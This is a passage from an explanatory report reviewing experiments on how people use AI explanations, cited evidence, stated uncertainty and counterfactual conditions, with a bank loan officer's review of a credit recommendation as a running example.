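In another experiment, people did choose to read the evidence. For *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recruited 208 lay people from six English-speaking countries to review an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. One was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, participants saw the verdict, the system's stated certainty and two boxes that revealed the evidence when clicked. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

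One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Both kinds of explanation quoted or summarised parts of the evidence.

About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed these rates.

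In the control group, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got an explanation. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study were also slightly less likely to open links if they had an explanation as well. Some readers evidently rely on a written explanation instead of the evidence.

The researchers removed the names of the sources so that familiar names wouldn't sway participants. Some participants complained, and some used a document's style to guess how reliable it was. They often found documents more credible when they contained statistics. A loan memo is full of figures, so the officer needs to see whether a figure such as £40,000 came from a payslip or from the applicant's own form.

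Every participant could open the evidence, so without a comparison group that lacked it, the experiment can't show that evidence kept people from accepting wrong verdicts. The pilot does suggest that evidence strongly attracts people's attention. When asked to judge whether each claim was true, pilot participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit, partly to make people pay attention to the system.

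### Why the results differ

People opened sources at different rates in these studies. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants did so in about 26% of the tasks that had links, whereas most people in the fact-checking experiment opened everything. Warren and colleagues point out that their evidence appeared next to the claim, so nobody had to leave the page. They also suggest that fact-checking may have felt more important than answering trivia. Importance seems less likely to be the main reason, because in an earlier experiment they cite, people clicked on only about 7% of sources for medical questions.

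The setting also affects how often people open sources. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud. These people opened sources about 64% of the time when they could, more than twice the rate of participants in the main online experiment. A loan officer who knows that a colleague will review the decision may open sources more often than one with 60 files to clear by Friday.

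The studies also seem to disagree about whether explanations cause overreliance. Explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues, but not significantly in the fact-checking experiment. The fact-checkers could compare the explanation with the evidence in the same window, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had at most a set of links and Irons and colleagues' explanation group had no access to the article. The fact-checkers' explanations also pointed to particular passages, so a reader could see when an explanation misrepresented a document. Several participants said they had caught errors this way.

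The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they had an explanation of the verdict, and 35.5% when they had no explanation. This 4-point difference is close to the 4.6 points that Kim and colleagues found for an explanation without links. With about 70 people in each group and four wrong verdicts per person, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size. People who had an explanation of uncertainty used 32.1% of the wrong verdicts, less than those with no explanation, but that difference was also too small to be reliable.

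### Stated uncertainty and general warnings

A warning is supposed to make the officer doubt a claim, check it, and rely on it less if it fails the check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI systems that make things up, and found that nearly all measured reliance but few measured doubt or checking. If acceptance falls after a warning, people may have checked more, or they may have become more suspicious of everything.

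*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a small workshop study by Sohn, Hong and Park, directly measured how often people checked a chatbot's sources. Six people in a laboratory received quiz questions and the chatbot's answers. Some answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure", and every answer had a button that opened a source, which either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers with the phrase and 30% of those without it.

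The phrase expressing uncertainty lowered acceptance from 60% to 50% when the source was unrelated to the answer, and from about 63% to 57% when the source matched. The researchers conclude that stating uncertainty helps most with mismatched sources, but their evidence is a difference of about 3 percentage points among six people, with no significance tests.

Their figures are also hard to reconcile. They report that people who opened an unrelated source accepted the answer only 16% of the time. Combined with the overall rates, this would mean that people who didn't open the source accepted almost every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of answers with a matching one, even though they couldn't have told the two apart without looking. The averages may come from different sets of trials, but until someone repeats the study with more people, the increase in checking is the only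 result worth acting on, and only as a reason to run a larger test.

Half of the chatbot's answers were correct, whether or not the source matched, so rejecting an answer because its source is irrelevant can be a mistake. If the officer finds no late payments on the cited page of the credit file, that page doesn't support the claim, but the payments may appear on another page.

Much larger experiments show that people respond to stated confidence even when it carries no information. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Each screenshot had a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed, or no indicator. The researchers varied the stated confidence independently of whether the answer was correct. One incorrect answer gave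 a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence indicator rated it at 3.62. Ratings for correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the stated confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. Both effects were very small, and the differences between kinds of indicator were even smaller.

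The indicators no longer affected trust once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. This doesn't count against the indicators, because people who already know whether an answer is right don't need a hint. A bigger limitation is that participants saw only screenshots, so they couldn't open the sources. The experiment therefore measured first impressions and couldn't show whether an indicator would lead anyone to check.

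Stated certainty had a larger effect when people had to make a decision. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones, although the high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right. A confidence figure that nobody has compared with past results may therefore sway officers for no good reason.

Officers may also misread the figure. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as how closely the answer matched its source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer. A plain count is harder to misread, for example "100 of the last 500 applicants who left this box blank had enough other income to change the result".

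Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one randomised trial they describe, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment they describe, 400 people solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. A permanent disclaimer reduced overreliance in some settings, as did highlighting the words the model was unsure about, but neither generally made people better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the system when they shouldn't have.

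This makes sense, because a notice that appears on every memo gives the officer no reason to check one memo rather than another. More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence limited, but they cite an experiment with three kinds of task in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors. For the bank, such a description might read "this rule does not take guarantors into account".

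Flagged assumptions are specific too, but none of these experiments tested them, so the case for showing them to reviewers depends on this analogy and on the arithmetic in an earlier section. The experiments also didn't vary the number of warnings, so they don't show how many an officer will read before ignoring the rest, and the advice to keep the list short is based only on common sense.

### Laying out the memo

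Of the earlier recommendations, the evidence most clearly supports showing the passage beside the claim. In the bank's memo, this might look as follows:

| Claim | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Debt payments are £18,000 a year | Credit file, page 2: "Personal loan, £833 a month"; "Car loan, £667 a month" |
| Two late payments in two years | Credit file, page 3: "Due 4 May, received 29 May"; "Due 4 August, received 20 August" |
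| No other income | Application form, page 1: question left blank |

The officer can check each row without opening the documents, and can see the blank answer as easily as the debts. If the applicant has already repaid the personal loan, the officer is more likely to find out by asking about "£833 a month" than by looking at a total of £18,000. Each row should still link to the full document, because an accurate quotation can leave out the entries around it, and claims that summarise a whole file need more than a line or two.

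The case for a written rationale is weaker. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who had only a rationale missed more than half of the errors, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a rationale undid most of the benefit of links. A bank could reasonably leave the rationale out of the officer's memo and show only the recommendation, the table and the counterfactual condition. If it includes one, each sentence should cite a row of the table, as the fact-checkers' explanations cited passages. The bank should also prompt the model to give evidence both for and against the recommendation. Irons and colleagues mention earlier work in which showing people the case for and against a claim reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

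None of these experiments compared short rationales with long ones, so the advice to keep them short is an inference. A shorter rationale gives the officer less to read before reaching the evidence and leaves less room for persuasive details that have no source. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, which also seems sensible, but they did not test it. A later section covers another possibility, asking for the officer's own view first.

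The bank can test which layout suits its officers on old applications whose correct outcome it knows. It could give half the officers the table alone and the other half the table with a rationale, and include some recommendations it knows to be wrong. It should log which documents the officers open, and compare how many wrong recommendations each group accepts and how many right ones each group rejects. If the rationale leads officers to approve sound applications faster but also to refuse more applicants with undeclared rent, the bank will have to decide whether the time saved justifies those refusals.

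## How reviewers use counterfactual conditions

The last sentence of the bank's memo is harder to interpret than a citation because "If debt payments had been £8,000 a year" describes a hypothetical applicant, while the officer has to decide about the actual one.

### Eight judges and a pretrial risk tool

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) studied how experienced reviewers respond to counterfactual conditions. They recruited eight sitting judges from two American states, with an average of 16 years as judges. All eight worked in courts that use the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The tool takes nine facts, such as the defendant's age and earlier failures to appear in court, and scores the risks of a missed hearing and a new arrest from 1 to 6. A locally agreed table turns the scores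 into a recommendation, which the researchers labelled from A (least restrictive) to F.

With only nine inputs, a program can try every combination. The researchers kept those that were internally consistent, differed from the defendant's record in only one fact and led to a different recommendation. The judges saw these counterfactuals in two red boxes, one for changes that would make the recommendation less restrictive and one for changes that would make it more restrictive.

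The judges thought aloud over video calls as they worked through invented cases based on real ones. For each case they made a decision using the tool's recommendation, then saw the counterfactuals and could change their decision.

All eight judges mistook the counterfactuals for facts. One read a counterfactual with one missed hearing instead of two and concluded that the defendant had missed only one. The two counterfactual boxes then made no sense, because the same record can't have become both better and worse, and several judges asked which box was the real one. When a counterfactual added a pending charge, they wanted to know what the charge was. Judges also revised decisions because of this misreading. Yacoby and colleagues point out that in a real court, a judge could detain someone because of a conviction that person doesn't have.

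Once the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges returned to their original decisions and ignored the counterfactuals. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?"

The researchers had hoped that judges would treat the counterfactuals as evidence about the tool. For example, a judge might trust a recommendation less if one more missed hearing would move the defendant from a monthly phone call to home detention. Only one judge came close to doing this, saying that a jump of several steps would "give me some pause about the underlying math". The same judge could also imagine using a counterfactual in a hearing to decide which parts of a defendant's history to ask about.

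Coaching made little difference. The first four judges had a short tutorial and some comprehension questions. The other four also had a live presentation with examples of how to use a counterfactual. For instance, if a small difference in age would change the recommendation, a judge who thought that difference unimportant could adjust for it. These four could all summarise what the explanations meant, but they still misread them in actual cases, and ignored them after being corrected.

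Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Lawyers learn to ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not what would follow if the defendant had a different past. That may be right, but the interviews suggest a simpler explanation. Several judges said they paid little attention to the risk scores and looked mainly at the charge and the record. Someone who doesn't rely on a score has little reason to care what would change it, and coaching on counterfactuals won't alter that. The procedure may also have added to the confusion, because asking people to reconsider after showing them something new suggests that something relevant has changed.

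Eight judges are enough to show that the misreading is common. If only two thirds of judges were prone to it, eight in a row would still make it about 4% of the time. The evidence that coaching fails is much weaker. Even if coaching worked for half of all judges, it would fail with four in a row about 6% of the time. These calculations treat the judges as a random sample, but the researchers found some of them through other participants. The defendants were invented, so nobody can say whether the judges were wrong to leave their decisions alone.

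### Therapists assessing movement after a stroke

Counterfactuals helped reviewers more in a clinical experiment. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee, 2023) summarises Lee's joint work with Chong Jun Chew, in which seven therapists and ten lay people assessed how well stroke survivors moved. Each participant used an AI system with two kinds of explanation. One listed how much each measurement, such as a joint angle, had contributed to the system's assessment. The other, a counterfactual, showed how an abnormal movement would have to change for the system to classify it as normal.

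With either kind of explanation, people were more accurate than they were alone when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21% compared with the lists. It is unclear from the summary whether this is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If people had accepted half of the wrong assessments with the lists, they would have accepted about 40% with counterfactuals under the first reading and 29% under the second.

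Lee suggests that people think more analytically when they have to consider what would change the output. Another possible reason is that a therapist can compare the proposed movement with the patient's actual movement, whereas the judges had nothing to compare with a defendant who had one fewer conviction. Therapists also overrelied on the AI less than lay people did with both kinds of explanation. The study had only 17 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

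Participants found the lists more useful and less frustrating, trusted them more and were more willing to use them again. A bank that let its officers choose the format might therefore end up with the one that leads them to miss more errors.

### Lay people predicting reoffending

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, ran a much larger test. They asked 559 American online workers to estimate, for 30 real defendants each, how likely the person was to commit another crime before trial. One group worked alone and another saw a model's risk score. The other four groups saw the score with an explanation:

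- three counterfactuals that could change any of the model's six inputs
- three counterfactuals limited to age, earlier convictions and the seriousness of the charge
- a full list of the factors that raised or lowered the score
- only the strongest factor in each direction.

The researchers measured accuracy by squaring the difference between each estimate and the outcome, averaging the squares, and subtracting that average from 1. Someone who estimates an 80% chance that a person will reoffend scores 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, if the person does. The researchers also calculated how much of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the model each group closed.

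| What participants saw | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and full list of factors | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score and strongest factors | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score and unrestricted counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and restricted counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |

The model alone scored 0.80. All the groups with explanations did better than people working alone, but none significantly improved on the score by itself.

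When the model had wrongly predicted whether someone would reoffend, people with unrestricted counterfactuals made better predictions than people with only the score. This encouraging result is not visible in the overall figures, and no other explanation had the same effect. The group with unrestricted counterfactuals was also the only one whose opinion of the model's accuracy tracked its actual accuracy on their cases.

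Ibrahim and colleagues take the result on wrong predictions as a sign that explanations could disguise a model's errors. This is hard to follow, since people did better on those cases. A more serious worry is that the result is due to chance. With four explanations each tested at the usual 5% level, the probability that at least one would appear to matter even if none did is almost one in five. These participants may also have followed the model less, which would help when it was wrong and hurt when it was right. That would fit their slightly lower overall accuracy.

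The software generated the counterfactual examples at random, and one participant stopped reading them because they involved "really high numbers of other convictions" or extreme differences in age. Another found them irrelevant because they did not explain the model's actual score.

But one participant noticed that the model would have given a defendant a lower risk score if he had had *more* juvenile charges. More charges ought to count against him, so this result is a good reason to doubt the system. Reviewers should catch such faults, and a list of the strongest factors might not have revealed this one.

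### A hiring experiment with false counterfactuals

A counterfactual can also hide a fault if nobody has checked that it is valid. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, asked online participants to choose between pairs of job candidates. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. Participants judged 20 pairs alone, then 20 with recommendations from a supposed AI system, then 20 more alone. The analysis covered 294 people.

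The recommendations were biased by gender. When a man and a woman competed, the system always recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others. Half of the groups also saw a counterfactual, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." This was untrue, because the system considered only gender in mixed pairs, so no increase in the education score would have changed the recommendation.

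Participants followed about 70% of recommendations when the candidates were comparable. Someone who ignored the system would agree with it about half the time, so a 70% rate is consistent with the recommendation having determined about 40% of the choices. Counterfactuals did not significantly change this rate or people's trust in the system. Only eight of the 294 participants reported noticing a systematic bias, while 51 speculated about how the system chose, for example that it gave extra weight to education.

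Surprisingly, in the final 20 pairs, people who had seen recommendations without counterfactuals shifted towards the gender the system had favoured, while those who had seen counterfactuals shifted towards the other gender.

Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people resist the system's preferences, perhaps without realising why. They did not test this, and there are other possibilities. For example, each counterfactual drew attention to how the rejected candidate might have won, which could have made people more sympathetic to similar candidates later. The result comes from only the 130 participants who judged pairs with equal total scores both before and after using the system. The difference between the groups was statistically clear, but it needs to be replicated.

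The reversal is not evidence that counterfactuals make people fairer, because preferring women is no more accurate than preferring men when the candidates are equally qualified. The experiment also doesn't show how people respond to true counterfactuals. In the groups where the system favoured men, a true one would have been "If candidate B had been the man and candidate A the woman, I would have recommended candidate B." Far more than eight people would probably have noticed the bias if they had read that. This is another reason for the bank to run every counterfactual condition before including it in a memo.

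### Contrasting the recommendation with the likely human choice

An explanation can also compare two possible decisions without changing any facts about the case. This is called a contrastive explanation, and it gives the reasons for choosing one option over another. It is most useful when the other option is the one the reader was going to choose. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that predicts which option the reader would have chosen.

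Participants had to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. They read that many people would choose resistance training, which builds muscle better, but that the system recommended pilates because it does more for flexibility.

To predict what people would choose, the researchers first collected unaided choices from lay people. They then trained a simple model to distinguish the exercise each person chose from the ones they didn't, using differences in intensity, goals and preferences. The model's weights estimate how much each factor matters to an average person. For a new case, the system uses these weights to score every exercise and takes the highest-scoring one that differs from its own recommendation as the predicted choice.

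A separate set of weights, learned from an exercise scientist's choices, shows where the two options differ. If the recommended exercise scores higher on flexibility and the likely human choice scores higher on muscle building, the explanation mentions both. GPT-4 then writes the explanation.

The bank could do something similar with its officers' past decisions. Suppose those decisions fit a rule like the bank's, except that officers take off 0.2 points instead of 0.6 for every 10 percentage points of debt payments. The officers' rule gives our applicant 0.3, so a typical officer would approve. The system gives −1.5, and the difference comes entirely from how the two rules weigh debt payments. The memo could then state that officers often approve applicants with this income, and that the system recommends refusal because it gives more weight to debt payments.

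In the experiment, 628 American adults each chose exercises for five people without AI help, then for 14 people with or without it, then for five more without it. The AI's recommendations were right in about 71% of cases.

| Help during the 14 cases | Correct afterwards, working alone | Correct during the 14 cases | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation of the recommendation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
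| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who had no help got 32% of the final five cases right. Contrasts with the predicted choice taught people significantly more than ordinary explanations did, without a significant loss of accuracy. People shown contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise got 41% right, so predicting the human choice probably helped, but the difference between the two kinds of contrast was inconclusive.

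Contrasts with people's actual choices did no better than contrasts with predicted choices. Participants in the actual-choice group had to choose before they saw any advice, and then read why the system's option was better. They felt less competent and less free than people who saw the contrast before choosing.

The gains in skill did not help people resist bad advice. The design may partly explain this, because whenever the recommendation was wrong, the exercise in the predicted contrast was wrong too, and usually worse. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if the alternative were sometimes the right answer. The learning test came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts.

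If the bank's officers give debts less weight than the rule does because they know something about local borrowers, a contrast in the memo could lead them to abandon a sound judgement. One remedy is to present the case against the recommendation instead. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested such counter-explanations, showing them only when a user's reported trust reached 8 out of 10. Overreliance fell, and final decisions became more accurate in almost all settings.

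When only two decisions are possible, the loan officer can easily guess the alternative. Buçinca and colleagues expect contrasts to be more useful when there are many options, so a bank that could approve, refuse, lend less or ask for a guarantor would have more reason to use them.

### Single values and ranges

The bank can state its condition as a single value, "£8,000", or as a range, "£8,000 or less". *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats in a study where 236 online participants estimated Dutch house prices. Participants saw a model's estimate either without an explanation or with a list of influential features, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. The counterfactuals described what would have lowered the model's estimate by 50,000.

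Only people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those with no explanation. However, single counterfactuals appeared to help almost as much, and the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, so Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior goes further than their results. None of the explanations made people better at predicting the model's estimate for a new house.

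In a later round, participants could let the model estimate the price or estimate it themselves. Those who had seen ranges chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanation, but only when they could see all ten of the house's features. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of them. People's own estimates tended to be further off than the model's, so the extra reliance may well have been sensible. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether ranges would help an officer recognise a bad recommendation.

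### What readers could do with the answer

| Study | Question behind the explanation | Readers | How they could use the answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacoby and colleagues | Which single fact would change the recommendation? | Judges | Question the tool, or ask about the fact in a hearing | No change in decisions |
| Lee | How would the movement have to change to count as normal? | Therapists and lay people | Compare it with the patient's movement | Less overreliance than with lists of factors |
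| Ibrahim and colleagues | What would move the defendant between high and low risk? | Lay people | Adjust their own estimate | No overall gain; better predictions when the model was wrong |
| Kuhl and Bush | Which higher score would have won the rejected candidate the job? | Lay people | Hardly at all, as the answer was false | Bias rarely noticed, later reversed |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Why this exercise and not the likely human choice? | Lay people | Apply the reason to the next case | More skill, same overreliance |
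| Röber and colleagues | What would lower the estimated price? | Lay people | Adjust their own estimate | Ranges beat no explanation |

The most promising results come from studies in which readers could use the explanation in their own task. A therapist could look at the patient again, and someone who had learned that pilates improves flexibility could use this for the next person. The judges, however, had to decide about a defendant whose record was fixed, and they saw no reason to consider a different record.

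Therapists resisted wrong assessments better than lay people did, but the judges' long professional experience did not help them read a counterfactual. Being able to act on a counterfactual isn't enough either. In the internship experiment described earlier, people readily did so and often lost a semester as a result. Because the studies differ in tasks, measures and sample sizes, these comparisons suggest what to try but can't establish why one study succeeded where another failed.

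Like the judges, the loan officer decides about one person with a fixed past, but the bank's record of that past may be wrong. If the applicant has already repaid the loan costing £10,000 a year, their debt payments are actually £8,000, and the counterfactual condition describes their real situation. The officer can therefore use the condition to decide which entry to check, a use that most of the judges did not see.

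### Wording the condition for a loan officer

The judges' mistakes suggest several changes to the bank's memo. Nobody has tested these changes with loan officers, and most are inferences from one small study.

The memo should give the recorded fact first and describe the counterfactual as a test that the bank ran on its system:

> The credit file shows debt payments of £18,000 a year. To test the system, we reran it with hypothetical lower payments and left the applicant's other details unchanged. It recommended approval at £8,000 a year or less.

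This wording is longer than the original sentence, but the officer is less likely to think that the applicant pays £8,000. The phrase "or less" is based on the experiment on ranges, and it is also exact for the bank's rule because lower debts always raise the score.

The layout should keep tests apart from facts. The judges saw the counterfactuals in red boxes, the same format as the tool's scores and recommendation, with two opposite sets of changes side by side. The memo could instead put each recorded fact and its tested value in the same row, under a heading such as "Tests of the system":

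| Recorded in the file | Value tested | Result | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments of £18,000 a year | £8,000 or less | Approve | Has the applicant repaid the personal loan (£833 a month)? |
| Other income left blank | About £11,300 a year or more | Approve | Does the applicant have other income? |
| Two late payments | None | Refuse | Nothing, unless another fact also changes |

All three tests check for changes that would lead to approval, so the officer doesn't have to interpret changes in opposite directions. The last column turns each test into a question about this applicant. The only support for doing this is a remark by the one judge who could imagine using counterfactuals to decide what to ask.

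The memo should also avoid inventing events. Judges who read about an extra pending charge wanted to know what it was, and an officer who reads "if there had been a third late payment" may look for it in the credit file. A condition that removes or corrects an existing entry causes less confusion. If the bank needs to test an invented event, for example to see how close an approval was to a refusal, it can report the result to the analysts who maintain the rule.

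The memo should follow the table with the question "Are any of the recorded facts wrong?" rather than "Do you want to change your decision?" The second question may have led the judges to think that the defendant had changed.

The bank can test the new wording cheaply by giving half its officers the old sentence and half the new one, with the same closed files, and asking them after each decision what the applicant's debt payments are. Anyone who answers £8,000 has made the judges' mistake. The question has to come after a decision on a real file, because judges who explained counterfactuals correctly in training still misread them when they had a defendant to consider.

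## Testing and challenging a recommendation, step by step

With the file's facts and the system's tests laid out in tables, the loan officer can review a recommendation in six steps:

1. Record a first view of the case before seeing the recommendation.
2. Open the sources for the facts that could change the result.
3. Check the assumption most likely to reverse the recommendation.
4. Rerun the system with whatever the checks turned up.
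5. Ask for the best case for the other decision.
6. Accept, change, reject or escalate, and write down why.

### The applicant with a rented flat

The officer first reads the payslips, credit file and application form, without seeing the score or the memo. After two minutes the officer writes, "I would refuse, and I'm fairly sure. The debts are high for this salary. Other income is unclear because that part of the form is blank." The software saves the note and then shows the recommendation, which is also to refuse.

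The officer and the system both worked from a file with the same blank box, so their agreement is not evidence that the applicant has no other income.

The officer next opens the sources for income and debts. The late payments can wait, because the memo's tests showed that correcting them alone wouldn't change the result. The payslips show £3,333 a month. The credit file, dated eight days earlier, shows money still owing on both the personal loan and the car loan, so the debt figure of £18,000 a year is current.

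The memo ranks "no other income" as the assumption most worth checking. The officer phones the applicant and asks what income they have besides a salary, without mentioning that about £11,300 would be enough, because knowing the threshold would give the applicant a reason to name a figure above it. The applicant lets out a flat for £1,000 a month. This income is now "reported", and it becomes "verified" once the officer has seen the tenancy agreement and bank statements showing 12 monthly deposits. The credit file shows no mortgage on the flat, and documented rent counts in full under the bank's policy.

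The officer enters an income of £52,000 and keeps debt payments at £18,000, so the debt percentage falls. The score rises from −1.5 to 0.08, as in the earlier calculation, and the system now recommends approval.

The margin is small, so the officer also tests a year in which the flat is empty for one month. With £11,000 in rent, the score is −0.04, and the system recommends refusal.

Since the system now recommends approval, the other decision is refusal. The officer asks the language model for the strongest evidence in the file for refusing, with a passage for each point. It lists the two late payments and a clause ending the tenancy in four months. The officer asks for older statements, which show that the flat has not stood empty in three years, and approves the loan with this note:

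> The application is approved. The original recommendation was to refuse, with a score of −1.5, on the assumption that the applicant had no other income. Statements and a tenancy agreement show £12,000 a year in rent. With that income included, the score is 0.08 and the recommendation is to approve. One empty month would bring the score below 0, but there have been none in three years.

Other findings would have led to other outcomes:

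| Outcome | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The decisive facts and assumptions hold, and nothing relevant is missing | The applicant has no other income and no guarantor |
| Change | The recommendation is nearly right | Approve, but only once the tenant has renewed |
| Reject | A verified fact defeats the recommendation | The rent defeats the original refusal |
| Escalate | The officer lacks the authority, can't resolve conflicting evidence or suspects a fault in the system | Changing only the recorded sex changes the result |

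### Accurate sources and a missing fact

Now suppose the applicant has no flat. The payslips and credit file are accurate, the applicant confirms by phone that they have no other income, and the score is still −1.5. Every check so far supports the refusal.

The officer then asks the language model for the best case for approving the loan. It cites a letter in the file in which a wealthy relative guarantees the whole loan. Rerunning the rule with different inputs could not have revealed this, because the rule has no input for guarantors. The officer confirms that the guarantee is signed and enforceable, that the relative can afford the payments and expects to make them if necessary, and that the bank's policy lets officers approve loans on this basis. Although nothing in the memo was wrong, the officer rejects the recommendation and approves the loan.

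The guarantee is a good reason to reject a recommendation because the score leaves it out. "Two late payments aren't so bad" would be a poor reason, since the rule already counts late payments. An officer who thinks the rule treats late payments too harshly should tell the analysts who maintain it, because the same complaint would apply to every applicant. The officer should also tell them about the guarantee. If officers often reject refusals because of guarantees, the rule may need to include them as a fourth input.

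### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

Recording a first view takes time, so a bank should want evidence that it helps. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They either chose first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

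| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Across all questions, the designs made almost no difference. People got 57% of ingredients right with them and 56% without them, so the designs must have made people do worse when the suggestion was right, by about 5 percentage points according to a rough calculation.

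These figures pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore supports making people think before they accept advice, but it doesn't show that choosing first works better than the other designs. In the exercise experiment described earlier, choosing first did not reduce overreliance. The benefit may also depend on the person. In the meal experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, forcing designs helped people choose a fully correct replacement only if they enjoyed demanding thinking.

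A first view may help mainly when the officer then tests it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best. Those who fixed on an early diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better.

Another reason to record a first view is that the bank otherwise can't tell whether a recommendation changed the officer's mind.

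### Asking about assumptions and what-ifs

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for office writing tasks, such as one based on a set of product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, some people answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some about what would happen if a key step changed, some answered both kinds and some answered neither.

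People given questions about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people given what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people given no questions. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that the assumption questions reduced overreliance.

A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks reversed the groups' ranking by accuracy. It also showed people doing better on flawed drafts than on sound ones, whereas the raw figures show them doing worse. These reversals could mean that the analysis swapped right and wrong answers, but the paper describes the new order as consistent with the old one and doesn't explain the change. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak support for either kind of question.

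The officer's checks also differ from these questions in that they produce new information. The officer phones the applicant and reruns the system, whereas the participants could only think about assumptions and imagine the effects of a change.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller would often omit the recommendation altogether rather than delay it. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which a person chooses which options to explore and the system gives evidence for and against each. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor selects one of them, basal cell carcinoma (a type of skin cancer). The tool then lists as evidence for that diagnosis the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding, and as evidence against it the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour.

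Miller argues that people can't blindly follow a recommendation they never receive. He also points out that ordinary explanations justify only the system's choice, so they don't help someone who suspects that another option is right. He acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore this evidence too, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person is accountable and has time.

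In *From Evidence to Decision*, Le and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with 302 lay people, who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that their model was wrong about half of them.

| What people saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with evidence | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
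| Evidence without the prediction it referred to | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

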